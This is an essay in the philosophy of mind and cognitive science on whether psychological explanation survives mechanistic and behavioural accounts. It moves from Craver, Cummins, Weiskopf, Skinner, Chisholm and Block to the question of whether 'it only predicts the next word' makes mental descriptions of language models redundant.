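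These levels are local and exist only within a particular mechanism. In 1958 Putnam, who later defended the autonomy of psychology, and Paul Oppenheim proposed a single ladder for all of nature, which ran from elementary particles through atoms, molecules, cells and organisms to social groups, with a science for each rung. Craver's account has no such ladder. Povich and Craver say it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses, unless we mean a particular horse and its own hippocampus. Even within one mechanism, two small parts may be neither on the same level nor on different ones, because neither is part of the other and they belong to different components. Craver accepts this, and says that being on the same level has no real significance in his account.

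Mechanists accept that wholes, not only their smallest parts, are real and do things. Two toothpicks, one laid across the other, can catapult a raisin, which neither could do alone. If someone rearranged the cells of a hippocampus into a bust of the Dalai Lama, the result would weigh the same but no longer process information. Kim agreed that wholes can do things their parts can't. His exclusion argument was about two properties of one whole, such as Anna's belief and the state of her brain, so it doesn't count against the hippocampus doing things its cells can't.

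### Explaining a capacity without mentioning parts

The philosopher Robert Cummins described a kind of explanation that doesn't seem to need parts. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that the heart's function helps to explain how an animal circulates its blood. Many philosophers had assumed that it explains why animals have hearts. Cummins objected that an artificial pump would circulate the blood too, so the need for circulation doesn't explain why there is a heart and not something else. He held more generally that what an item does explains the behaviour of the system that contains it.

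Cummins applied a related idea to psychology in a 1983 book. A functional analysis breaks a capacity into simpler capacities and shows how exercising them in the right order amounts to exercising the original one. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, recounts one of his examples. If you stare at a bright light and then walk towards a wall, the afterimage on the wall seems to shrink. Cummins explained this by your capacities to detect that something is visible, register the size of its image on the retina, judge its distance, and work out its size from the image size and the distance. Roughly, the size is the angle the image covers multiplied by the distance. The afterimage always covers the same patch of retina, so the angle is fixed. If it is two degrees, the afterimage should look about 14 centimetres wide on a wall four metres away, and 3.5 centimetres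 wide at one metre.

These are all capacities of the same person, and the analysis leaves open which parts of her, if any, are responsible for each. Cummins wrote that such an analysis "seems to put no constraints at all" on how the system divides into parts.

### Are functional analyses unfinished?

Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some structural details missing, and that supplying those details turns it into a full mechanistic explanation.

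A rival explanation of the shrinking afterimage shows why they might think this. Perhaps the visual system just compares the afterimage with the pattern on the wallpaper, without estimating distance. As you approach, each flower on the wallpaper covers more of your retina while the afterimage covers the same amount, so the afterimage spans fewer flowers. This predicts the same shrinking, from 14 centimetres of wallpaper to 3.5. Both explanations describe how a person *could* see the afterimage shrink. According to Craver, the correct one is the one whose steps correspond to real components and their activities. An analysis whose steps correspond to nothing in the brain either redescribes what we wanted to explain or describes a mere possibility.

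If this is right, evidence about a system's parts constrains psychology, because an analysis that needs a distance estimate is wrong about a brain in which nothing carries one. Piccinini concluded in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post about a draft of the paper, that psychological explanation is neither distinct from neuroscientific explanation nor autonomous. But the psychology is still needed. When a neuroscientist finds the cells that carry the distance estimate, the psychologist's description remains part of the explanation, which now also covers what the estimate consists of.

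*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* makes a different objection, that Piccinini and Craver rely on claims about what functional analyses should be to support a claim about what they are. A railway timetable would be more informative if it listed each train's engine type, but that doesn't make it an unfinished catalogue of engines. Similarly, a functional analysis would be better with more detail, but that doesn't show that it was a description of a mechanism all along. According to *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, the disagreement may depend on what a task is. If facts about mechanisms don't determine what the task is, analysing the task is different from describing a mechanism. This seems true of long division, since the rules of arithmetic determine what counts as doing it correctly. It is less clear for a task like recognising a face.

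### Models that don't match the parts

Weiskopf agrees that an explanation must do more than redescribe, but he thinks we can often tell from behaviour which analysis is correct. We could test the second explanation of the shrinking afterimage without looking inside anyone's brain, by asking people to walk towards a blank wall. If the afterimage still shrinks when there is no wallpaper to compare it with, that counts against the explanation.

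His main examples are computer models of psychological capacities. One of them, ALCOVE, models how people sort things into categories by comparing them with remembered examples. Suppose someone remembers one cat and one rabbit and sees a new animal. Its ear length differs from the cat's by 1 unit and from the rabbit's by 3, while its colour differs from the cat's by 3 units and from the rabbit's by 1. In a simple version of the calculation, we multiply each difference by the share of attention given to that feature, and add the results to get the new animal's distance *d* from each remembered animal. Its similarity to each is then *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>, and the probability of answering "cat" is its similarity to the cat divided by the sum of the two similarities.

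If attention is equally divided, both distances are 2 and the probability of "cat" is 50 per cent. If nine-tenths of attention goes to the ears, the distance to the cat is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, the distance to the rabbit is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and the probability of "cat" rises to about 83 per cent. The model therefore predicts how people's answers will change if an experimenter shifts their attention, which a summary of past answers would not do.

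ALCOVE has "gates" at which attention changes how much each feature counts. Weiskopf argues that the brain need not have a specific place where this happens. Attention must have this effect somehow, but the processes responsible could be spread over many regions that also do other things. Similarly, Just and Carpenter's model of how people understand sentences includes a limited supply of "activation". This stands for a mixture of neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and the connections between cells, rather than any single thing in the brain.

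Another of Weiskopf's examples is JIM, a model of object recognition in which special links let distant cells fire at the same moment. The links work infinitely fast, which JIM's designers, Hummel and Biederman, admitted was clearly incorrect. This seems a weaker example. Weiskopf says the links capture the fact that groups of neurons often fire together. If neurons never fired together, this part of the model would lose its support, even though the links were always fictional. So a model can depend on evidence about the brain without matching the brain part for part.

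Some mechanists reply that a part of a mechanism doesn't need to be in one place. Stuart Glennan counts cognitive models as mechanistic because they specify parts and how they interact, and he allows parts to be widely distributed. Weiskopf objects that if almost anything can count as a part, it is unclear what calling something a mechanism rules out. He wants to reserve the word "mechanism" for systems like the heart, which works only because its valves and chambers are in the right places. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "part".

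Povich and Weiskopf also disagree about evidence. Povich, in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, argues that ALCOVE, JIM and a third model Weiskopf discusses, SUSTAIN, are sketches of mechanisms after all. In the type of brain scanning he discusses, researchers usually fit a model to people's choices, calculate how the quantities inside the model should change from trial to trial, and look for brain activity that changes in the same way. A match does not prove that a brain region computes the quantity, because other things may vary with it, but it could help researchers choose between models that predict the same behaviour. For instance, ALCOVE stores each example separately, while SUSTAIN usually averages similar ones into clusters. Weiskopf says that the evidence for and against the two kinds of storage is largely behavioural. Love and Gureckis have suggested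 that the hippocampus builds SUSTAIN's clusters, a claim that needs evidence from the brain.

So psychologists can test a model without evidence about parts, and often have to, but they can't assume that such evidence will never count against it. Weiskopf can defend the model's value as an explanation without that assumption. ALCOVE might still best explain why someone's answers changed with her attention, even if a brain scan helped confirm the model.

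### Reduction without absorption

Bechtel (2007), in *Reducing psychology while maintaining its autonomy via mechanistic explanations*, tries to reconcile reduction with the autonomy of psychology. Mechanistic explanations are reductionist, he says, because they appeal to parts and their operations. But parts behave differently depending on how they are organised and what surrounds them, and researchers can't derive these facts by studying the parts in isolation. They have to discover them, usually with the tools of the higher-level sciences. For instance, a complete description of the NMDA receptor would not include a hidden platform or the fact that the mouse had learned where it was.

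This makes psychology autonomous as a field of research, but Fodor made the stronger claim that its explanations are autonomous. Psychologists could be indispensable for discovering how a brain is organised even if a neuroscientist could state the final explanation without psychological vocabulary.

But some higher-level description should also remain in the final explanation, because something counts as a component only in relation to what the whole is doing. McClamrock points out that if we thought the heart was for making noises, we would study the resonant frequencies of its chambers. If we thought a computer was for emitting radio signals, we would measure its clock frequency and ignore the difference between its zeros and ones. Likewise, a neuroscientist looking for the mechanism of spatial memory has to start by assuming that the animal remembers where things are. If she later learns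 that it was following a smell, she will have to look for a different mechanism. The explanation therefore has to include a description of what the animal is doing, though whether that description must be psychological is a further question.

### Three questions to ask at every level

Marr's levels are levels of description, so they don't fit into Craver's hierarchy of parts. McClamrock objects that Marr conflated changes of grain with changes of context. He suggests treating Marr's levels as three kinds of question about any level at which a system processes information: what the procedure is, what it contributes to the larger system, and what carries out its basic steps. His examples come from a program written in Lisp, a programming language, and from the machine instructions that a computer translates such programs into.

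| Level of organisation | What does this step contribute? | What is the procedure? | What carries it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp program | Finds the student with the best exam mark | Take the first item on the list | A sequence of machine instructions |
| Machine instructions | Sets the carry digit for an addition | Store the contents of register A at a certain address | Electronic circuits |

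The answer in the last column of the first row is more software, so an implementation doesn't have to be physical. McClamrock used this to criticise a 1985 debate about neural network models of memory. Donald Broadbent held that traditional psychological theories described the algorithm, while the networks only described its implementation. James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who had built the networks, replied that their models were the algorithmic ones. McClamrock saw no point in arguing over which was the real algorithmic level, since there might be several.

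His proposal also makes the contrast between psychological and mechanistic explanation less sharp. A memory buffer helps explain how someone repeats a telephone number, and the buffer may itself be explained by the activity of cells. If the buffer is a real part of the person, an explanation that cites it is both psychological and mechanistic. This doesn't hold for a belief about when the bakery closes, because the belief belongs to the whole person.

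### What if there are no tidy levels?

Other philosophers doubt that nature divides into levels neatly enough for the word to be useful. They sometimes draw on William Wimsatt, though he isn't a sceptic himself. He thinks of levels as sizes at which things are especially regular and predictable, and he treats them as real in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (Wimsatt 1994). He counts something as real if we can detect it in several independent ways. If three independent methods each have a one in five chance of misleading us, the chance that all three mislead us is one in 125.

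But Wimsatt also thinks that levels break down where parts and wholes are too entangled, as they often are in living things. There he prefers to speak of perspectives. An anatomist and a geneticist, for example, may study the same animal using different variables, though neither is describing the parts of what the other describes. Where even perspectives are hard to separate, he uses the term "causal thickets".

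Angela Potochnik and Brian McGill object to the idea of universal levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) illustrates their argument with whales and yeast. Both are organisms, but a whale's parts include organs and tissues, while a yeast cell's include a nucleus and a membrane, so there is no single level just below "organism". The bacteria in the whale's gut are a further problem, since they are organisms and also parts of one. Markus Eronen thinks we should replace talk of levels with clearer ideas, such as scale. We can measure the size of an object or the speed of a process without first deciding which level it is on.

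Most of these objections do not affect Craver's local levels, since he never said that whales and yeast divide into the same kinds of parts. Eronen could reply that if levels are only relations between parts and wholes, we may as well talk about parts and wholes. Povich and Craver see their account as keeping what was useful in the ordinary idea of a level and discarding the rest. Little of substance seems to depend on which side is right.

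If the sceptics are right, some common arguments fail. We can't assume that a molecular explanation is better because it is at a lower level, or that neuroscience can't challenge an explanation by beliefs because that explanation is at a higher one. But the questions about vocabulary, evidence and explanatory worth don't require a hierarchy of levels, and neither does the difference between what a person does and what a part of her does.

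### Persons and their parts

The distinction between personal and subpersonal explanation is central to Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969). If you ask a man why he snatched his hand off the stove, he will say that it hurt. If you ask how he knew that it hurt, or what it was about the pain that made him want it to stop, he has nothing useful to add. To explain more, we have to talk about his nerves and brain instead of the man. But subpersonal explanations need not be purely physical. Weiskopf notes that Freud's theories and much of social psychology use beliefs and desires, while cognitive psychologists typically propose subpersonal states that represent things.

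John McDowell and Jennifer Hornsby have defended versions of the view that subpersonal explanations can't replace personal ones. McDowell distinguishes between what enables a person to have a mental state and what the state consists in. Suppose Ben believes that 51 is not prime because he has noticed that it is 3 times 17. A description of the mechanisms in his brain might explain how he can multiply and keep numbers in mind, and he couldn't have reached his conclusion without some such mechanisms. But "51 is 3 times 17" is a reason to believe that 51 is not prime because of arithmetic, not because of those mechanisms, and it would be just as good a reason for someone with a very different brain. A similar description could also explain how a classmate came to believe that 51 is prime, and we couldn't tell from the two descriptions alone which of them had reasoned well.

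This seems right about what makes a reason good, but it leaves open whether Ben holds his belief *for* that reason. Davidson pointed out in 1963 that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Ben might know that 3 times 17 is 51 and still believe that 51 is not prime only because his teacher told him. The obvious way to distinguish the two cases is by what caused or sustains his belief, in which case facts about the mechanism may be relevant after all.

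We can often tell, without examining the mechanism, whether Ben is relying on factors when he says that 51 is not prime. If he is, he should be able to work out that 57 is not prime either, and he should become less confident about 51 if we persuade him that he has multiplied wrongly. But if he had memorised a long list of numbers with a stock explanation for each, he might pass the first test and perhaps the second. We would then need harder questions, or some evidence about how he was producing his answers.

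## How far can behaviour be explained without psychological words?

We can test Ben's reasoning by asking him about 57 and noting what he says, but we still describe the test in psychological words such as "persuade" and "confident". For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists tried to avoid such words. John B. Watson, who coined the term "behaviourism", proposed in 1913 that psychology should study behaviour instead of conscious experience. Under the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls methodological behaviourism, psychologists should not concern themselves with mental states at all.

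### Skinner's programme

B. F. Skinner went further, saying that his "radical behaviorism" studied behaviour apart from internal explanations, "mental or physiological" (reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*). He didn't deny that things happen inside an animal but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, objected that they are "not relevant" to predicting and controlling what it does.

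In Skinner's typical experiment, a rat in a box presses a bar, which releases a food pellet, and the rat then presses the bar more often. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer because it has this effect. If pellets come only when a light flashes, the rat comes to press the bar only when the light flashes. An experimenter can also train complicated behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it. All of this can be described without saying that the rat wants or expects food. These methods had practical successes, including treatments for phobias and addictions.

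In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner extended this approach to speech, hoping to predict what people say from their present surroundings and their history of reinforcement. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, objected that Skinner's terms had a clear meaning in the laboratory but lost it when he applied them to conversation.

One of Skinner's examples was someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner thought that subtle properties of the painting controlled this response. But the viewer might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?", and Skinner would have had to find a different controlling property for each remark. An experimenter can flash a light and predict that a rat will press a bar, but nobody knows which property of the painting is the stimulus until the viewer speaks, so "the stimulus" just means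 whatever the viewer had in mind.

Chomsky made the same complaint about reinforcement. Skinner said that people find it reinforcing to play the music they like, and that a writer's reinforcement might come from readers centuries later. Chomsky thought "X is reinforced by Y" had become a substitute for "X wants Y", "X likes Y" and "X wishes that Y were the case", and that it hid the differences between them. Responses are no easier to identify without psychological words. The philosopher Ned Block points out that the same motions might be throwing if they have one mental cause, and a dance to get ants off if they have another.

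Skinner's defenders reply that he was interpreting everyday speech in the book and never claimed to be reporting an experimental study. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the book lacks data, but it doesn't show how to identify a stimulus before the speaker responds.

Chomsky's review shows that Skinner had renamed psychological states instead of doing without them, but not that doing without them is impossible. Chomsky thought that to predict what a complex organism will do, we need to know how it processes information. That is a reason to study what is inside it, but not necessarily to talk about beliefs. In one experiment he cites, rats that had explored a maze without any reward made far fewer errors, once food was introduced, than rats that hadn't explored it. The rats that had explored the maze had learned something that their behaviour didn't show until there was food. Whether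 we call what they learned a map or a change in their synapses, explaining their behaviour means looking inside the rats, which Skinner didn't want to do.

The behaviourist view of learning has lasted better. Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, says the idea of a single general-purpose learning process is still influential in connectionism, the study of neural networks. But a network's training history affects its answers only through the weights it leaves behind, so even a complete record of that history does not show how the network produces an answer.

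### Chisholm's circle

Some philosophers hoped to define mental words in terms of behaviour, so that we could keep the words without assuming anything about what is inside. The best-known objection draws on Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher who held that only mental phenomena have intentionality. Chisholm's *Perceiving* (1957) restated this as a claim about sentences. Diogenes can look for an honest man even if there aren't any, but he can't sit in a tub unless there is one. James can believe that there are tigers in India whether or not there are. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command, but not that the man who would succeed Truman was, although he was the same man.

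Chisholm called sentences with any of these features intentional. He claimed that we never need such sentences to describe what is merely physical. For example, instead of "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12", we can say that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, it produces a slip marked 12. But he thought that to describe believing, wanting and the like, we need either intentional sentences or terms that we don't need for anything else.

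To prove him wrong, someone would have to define belief without such sentences or terms. Trying to define Anna's belief that it will rain shows why this is difficult.

| State | Proposed definition | A case it gets wrong | What we would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it will rain | She will take her umbrella | She wants to get wet | A desire to stay dry |
| Believes it will rain | She will take her umbrella if she wants to stay dry | She thinks the umbrella is broken | A belief about the umbrella |
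| Believes it will rain | She will say "yes" if you ask her whether it will rain | She wants to reassure a nervous bride | A desire to answer honestly |
| Believes it will rain | She will be surprised if it doesn't rain | It doesn't rain, but she mistakes a neighbour's sprinkler for rain | What she takes the water to be |
| Wants to stay dry | She will take her umbrella if it is going to rain | She thinks it will be sunny | A belief that it will rain |

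To define the belief, we had to mention a desire, and to define the desire, we had to mention the belief we started with.

Chisholm gives similar examples for speech and expectation. Rudolf Carnap had suggested, roughly, that what a word means for a speaker depends on which objects he is willing to apply it to. But suppose Karl, who speaks German, mistakes a fox for a dog and calls it "Hund". On Carnap's definition, a fox would then count as a "Hund" in Karl's sense. We could fix the definition by saying that Karl applies "Hund" to whatever he *believes* to be a dog, but then we can't use the meanings of words to define belief.

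Chisholm thought expectation was the most promising case. If Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes, we might describe him as being in a bodily state that meeting her would "fulfil" and not meeting her would "disrupt". But he might meet her and take her for somebody else. He might also meet her there while believing he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised to see her. We can exclude these cases only by mentioning what he takes her to be and where he believes he is.

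Chisholm showed that several definitions fail, but this doesn't prove that every definition must fail. He allowed that some simple expectations of infants and animals might be definable without intentional terms.

David Lewis described a way out of the circle in the early 1970s, by defining the belief and the desire together. Suppose Anna has two internal states, X and Y. Forecasts of rain tend to cause X, unpleasant experiences of wet clothes tend to cause Y, and X and Y together tend to make her take her umbrella. With enough clauses like these, we can define her belief as whatever plays the role of X and her desire as whatever plays the role of Y. The clauses don't use the words "belief" or "desire", but the definition isn't behaviourist, because X and Y are internal states that cause things. Philosophers also dispute whether any list of causes and effects could make X a belief about *rain*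 and not, for instance, about what forecasters say.

### Brentano's conclusion and Quine's

Brentano and Chisholm concluded that we can't describe minds fully without intentional language. W. V. Quine agreed in *Word and Object* (1960) that we can't translate this language into any other, but concluded that it has no place in strict science. He thought a description of what the world is ultimately like should mention only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms. He was happy to keep using words like "believes" in daily life, and didn't think anyone could manage without them.

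Irreducibility alone doesn't support Quine's conclusion. As Fodor pointed out, we can't translate "payment" into the language of physics either, and nobody bans it from economics. But Quine also objected that sentences about belief can become false when we replace one term for a thing with another, which he didn't allow in strict science. If Anna paid Ben, and Ben is the tallest man in the village, then she paid the tallest man in the village. But if she believes that Ben is honest, she may not believe that the tallest man in the village is honest, because she may not know that Ben is the tallest.

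Quine also doubted that there is always a fact about what someone believes. In his example, a linguist hears a villager say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. Quine argued that she could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", and that both would fit everything the villager was disposed to say if she adjusted her translations of other words to match. If nothing else could settle what the villager means, nothing could settle exactly what he believes either. Most critics think that other facts, about the villager's brain or how he came to use the word, could favour one translation even when his behaviour doesn't.

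### Could it turn out that nobody has beliefs?

Quine let us keep talking about beliefs outside science, but in 1981 Paul Churchland defended a more radical view, eliminativism. He argued that folk psychology is a theory, with generalisations such as "If someone wants something and believes that an action will get it, she will normally do it". Theories can be false, and when chemists gave up the theory of phlogiston, they concluded that there was no such thing. Churchland thought we might likewise conclude that there are no beliefs. He complained that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how people catch a ball on the run, that it has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and that it doesn't fit well with what we know about the brain.

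Churchland also rejected the argument that multiple realisation protects psychology. An alchemist could have said that "the spirit of mercury" named a functional state that many different microstructures could realise, but this would have been a poor reason to keep alchemy. Churchland is right that multiple realisation can't show that a theory is worth keeping, but people who defend the autonomy of psychology usually also argue that its generalisations are true.

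The quickest reply to eliminativism is that it refutes itself, because Churchland must believe it to assert it. He compared this reply to the argument that anyone who denies the existence of a "vital spirit" must lack one and therefore be dead. The reply depends on the assumption that asserting something requires a belief, and that assumption is part of the theory he rejects.

Terence Horgan and James Woodward gave a better reply in 1985, that folk psychology was never meant to explain sleep or how people catch a ball. Fodor stressed how well it does what it is meant to do. If a stranger from another city phones Fodor and he agrees to lecture there on Tuesday, the stranger can predict that Fodor will be on a certain plane, which nobody could predict from his neurons. Churchland could answer that astronomers predicted eclipses for centuries while believing that the sun went round the earth.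 Still, whatever replaces folk psychology will have to explain why such predictions work.

Beliefs could exist even if much of folk psychology is false. People were once badly wrong about what stars are, but stars still existed. There is no agreed rule for deciding whether a discovery shows that something doesn't exist, as with phlogiston, or that we were mistaken about what it is.

### Explaining and explaining away

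Skinner often suggested that once we know what controls someone's behaviour, we can see that her reasons had nothing to do with it. Dennett replied in a 1978 essay, *Skinner Skinned*, that this confuses explaining something with explaining it away. If engineers trace every step by which a chess computer came to move its knight, they have explained the move. But they haven't ruled out that the computer moved the knight to protect its queen, because the circuits they traced may be how it protects its queen.

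Some discoveries do explain reasons away. In one of Dennett's favourite examples, a *Sphex* wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow and goes inside, apparently to check that all is well, before dragging it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. In the usual version, she did this forty times. Jean-Henri Fabre, who first described the behaviour, reported that some other wasps soon stopped checking, so not all of them are this rigid. But if a wasp keeps checking a burrow she has just checked, that is good evidence that she isn't doing it because she thinks something might have got in.

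A man who is mugged for the first time, at gunpoint, hands over his wallet. He has never been rewarded for doing this, so Skinner would have to say that it belongs to some more general type of behaviour for which he has been rewarded. Even if that is true, the man would probably have acted differently if the gun had obviously been a toy, or if the mugger had asked for his coat. A mechanism that makes him respond to such differences is compatible with explaining his action by his reasons. This is the useful part of Dennett's point, but it only answers one bad argument against explanations by reasons, and doesn't show that any particular explanation of this kind is true.

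### Morgan's canon

Long before Skinner, animal psychologists had a rule for cases like the wasp. C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that we should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by a lower one. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn this by putting his head through the railings in various places until he happened to lift the latch, and it took him weeks to do it reliably. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

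Morgan admitted that it often seems simpler to suppose that an animal reasons as we do, but argued that a simple explanation isn't necessarily a true one. He therefore didn't intend this rule, now called Morgan's canon, as a preference for simpler explanations, though people often treat it as one.

It can also be hard to say which explanation is simpler. The psychologist Neal Miller gave an example in 1959. Going without water, eating dry food and being injected with salt solution each make a rat drink more, press a bar more often for water, and tolerate more bitter quinine in it. If we connect each of the three causes directly to each of the three effects, we need 3 × 3 = 9 links. If each cause instead makes the rat thirsty, and thirst produces each effect, we need only 3 + 3 = 6. With two causes and two effects, we would need four links either way, and with ten of each, 100 without thirst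 and 20 with it. Including thirst can therefore greatly reduce the number of links, but it adds an unobserved state.

Evidence can sometimes settle whether a single state is responsible, since anything that relieves the rat's thirst should then change all three effects together. But even a clear result wouldn't show that the state should be described in psychological terms, because it might be the concentration of salt in the rat's blood. Someone who follows Morgan's canon strictly will rarely credit an animal with a mental capacity it lacks, but may often overlook one that it has.

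### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy was much more willing than Morgan to use mental words. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He treated usefulness as a separate question, which depends on whether the ascription helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

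McCarthy applied this to a simple thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. He credited the thermostat with three possible beliefs (that the room is too hot, too cold or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's claim his favourite exaggerated claim about computers. McCarthy had made it partly to provoke people, and he agreed that a thermostat can be understood without ascribing beliefs to it.

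We don't need psychological words to explain the thermostat because Chisholm's circle doesn't arise. The thermostat has a single goal that never changes, so we can define "believes the room is too cold" as being in the state that normally turns on the heating. If someone cuts the wires, the heating will stay off even when the thermostat is in that state, but we can add "if the wires are intact" without mentioning another belief or desire. Anna, however, might leave her umbrella at home for many different reasons, and many of them are further beliefs and desires.

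We can describe what thermostats have in common without mentioning beliefs, though talking about beliefs is convenient. One thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends as it warms up and another a chip, but "its sensor is in the state that turns on the heating" applies to both, just as "it thinks the room is too cold" does.

McCarthy thought that beliefs were more useful for describing complicated programs, even when we have the complete code. He gave three reasons. We may not be able to observe a program's current state, a simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would establish some general facts about its behaviour. He said that all these reasons come from limits on what people can find out, whereas Fodor's argument for psychology didn't depend on them.

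### Block's machine

A thermostat does so little that a description of its behaviour leaves almost nothing out. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) described a machine at the other extreme, which can hold an hour-long conversation as sensibly as a person. He wanted to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. By "intelligent" he meant that it thinks or reasons at all.

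There are only finitely many conversations that two people could type in an hour. So a huge team of programmers could, in principle, list every one in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, a machine that stores this list finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on. Block thought that this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster".

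One objection to Block's argument is that it would make any machine's intelligence belong to its programmers. Block replied that programmers could give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would be its own. By contrast, if his machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun. He compared the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only copying each one's moves against the other. We can decide that the man's games are no evidence of his intelligence without changing the meaning of "intelligent".

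Block's argument seems right, and it counts against explaining behaviour only by what goes in and what comes out. Such an explanation might predict the replies of Aunt Bertha and the machine equally well but would miss an important difference between them. Suppose an engineer changes one entry on the list, so that the machine answers "Leeds" instead of "York" when asked where it was born. If we word the question differently, it will still answer "York". If Aunt Bertha came to believe she was born in Leeds, her answers to many questions would change, including some that don't mention her birth.

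A mechanistic explanation of the machine, unlike a purely behavioural one, loses very little by leaving out psychological words. "It found this conversation on the list and printed the next line" explains how the machine produced its reply, and adding that the machine believed anything would be misleading. We need psychological words only to describe the programmers, who put that line on the list because they thought it was a sensible thing for Aunt Bertha to say.

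Nobody could build Block's machine. If the person could choose from only a thousand sentences at each of thirty turns, there would be 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, possible sequences of remarks to prepare for, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which requires only that such a machine is possible in principle. But if a real machine could reply sensibly to anything we typed for an hour, we could rule out a complete list without looking inside, though we would still have to find out how the machine worked.

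## Does "it only predicts the next word" make psychological explanation redundant?

A language model doesn't store prepared conversations as Block's machine does, but many people think it can be explained just as briefly: it only predicts the next word. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who in 2023 called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that "does not think or consider". Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, named this style of argument "justaism".

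A careful version of the argument starts from what developers know about a language model. They have all its weights, which together with the text so far determine the probability of each possible next token. They also know how the weights got their values, because they chose a training procedure that makes the right next token more probable. So we can explain what the model does and how it came to do it without mentioning beliefs or desires, and adding them seems to explain nothing further.

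This version allows that models can do difficult things. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote Murray Shanahan as a proponent of the view they oppose in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, and he holds that predicting the next token is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has never seen. Replying that a model has proved a theorem therefore doesn't answer the argument, since the model also produced the proof one token at a time. The argument also differs from the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which put words together without understanding what the words mean. As Grzankowski and his co-authors point out, something that predicts words might use their meanings to do so, and real parrots don't predict words.

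### Does a complete description leave anything out?

Shevlin calls this the architectural redundancy argument and replies that descriptions at Marr's different levels don't compete. In his example, the body senses temperature by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and nerves carry out the comparison. Nobody thinks the facts about nerves show that the body isn't comparing anything, or that being cold isn't why someone put on a coat. If a complete lower-level description made mental terms redundant, a complete neuroscience would make them redundant for humans too. Churchland might welcome that result, but he argued against folk psychology on the grounds that it is false, not because a complete description of the brain would make it superfluous.

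A defender of the argument could say that we have reasons to think people have mental states before we do any neuroscience, while the only reason to ascribe them to a language model was to explain its output, which the arithmetic already does. But the arithmetic explains one output at a time. Suppose a model gives the same answer when we ask for the capital of France in English, in Welsh and with spelling mistakes. We could trace every multiplication in each case and still not know what the three cases have in common. Whatever they have in common may not be a belief, but the traces alone don't rule out a shared explanation.

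Shevlin's reply rebuts an argument against psychological explanation but doesn't give one for it. Marr's scheme has no level for beliefs, so describing a model at several levels doesn't show that it has any. Block's machine also has a purpose, a procedure and hardware, but mental terms are redundant there because the entries on its list don't depend on each other. To show that the same is true of a language model, someone would have to find out how its answers depend on each other. Knowing that it multiplies and adds doesn't help, because a network that produced gibberish would do the same.

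### What "predicts the next word" describes

The slogan "it only predicts the next word" is true of a language model's output, because each run of the network gives probabilities for one token. But someone typing an email also produces one letter at a time, and this tells us very little about how she decides what to write. The slogan also describes the first stage of training, but not the procedure that the trained network follows. To predict what comes after "4,817 × 36 =", a network might multiply, retrieve an answer learned in training, or produce a plausible number, and the slogan doesn't distinguish between these procedures.

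Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, also distinguishes a model that has finished this first stage from the product people use. After further training, developers add written instructions, stored information and tools such as a search engine. The product can treat some of the model's output as commands, carry them out and add the results to the text, so the model's next words depend on the results of its earlier ones. Lin therefore thinks the slogan is right about the original training but wrong as a complete account of the system. He also disagrees with people who take a fluent style as evidence of beliefs.

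Grzankowski and his co-authors ask why anyone who says that a model only predicts words wouldn't go further and say that it only crunches numbers. They think this goes too far because training adjusted the model's weights *in order to* predict words, which gave it that function. But developers then adjust the weights again so that the model answers questions and gives advice, so by the same reasoning it has become a question answerer.

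Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that language models are more like Play-Doh than WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so now it is a toy. Plenty of people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the manufacturer developed it to displace water and, as far as the researchers know, hasn't changed it to lubricate better, so they consider it still just a water displacer.

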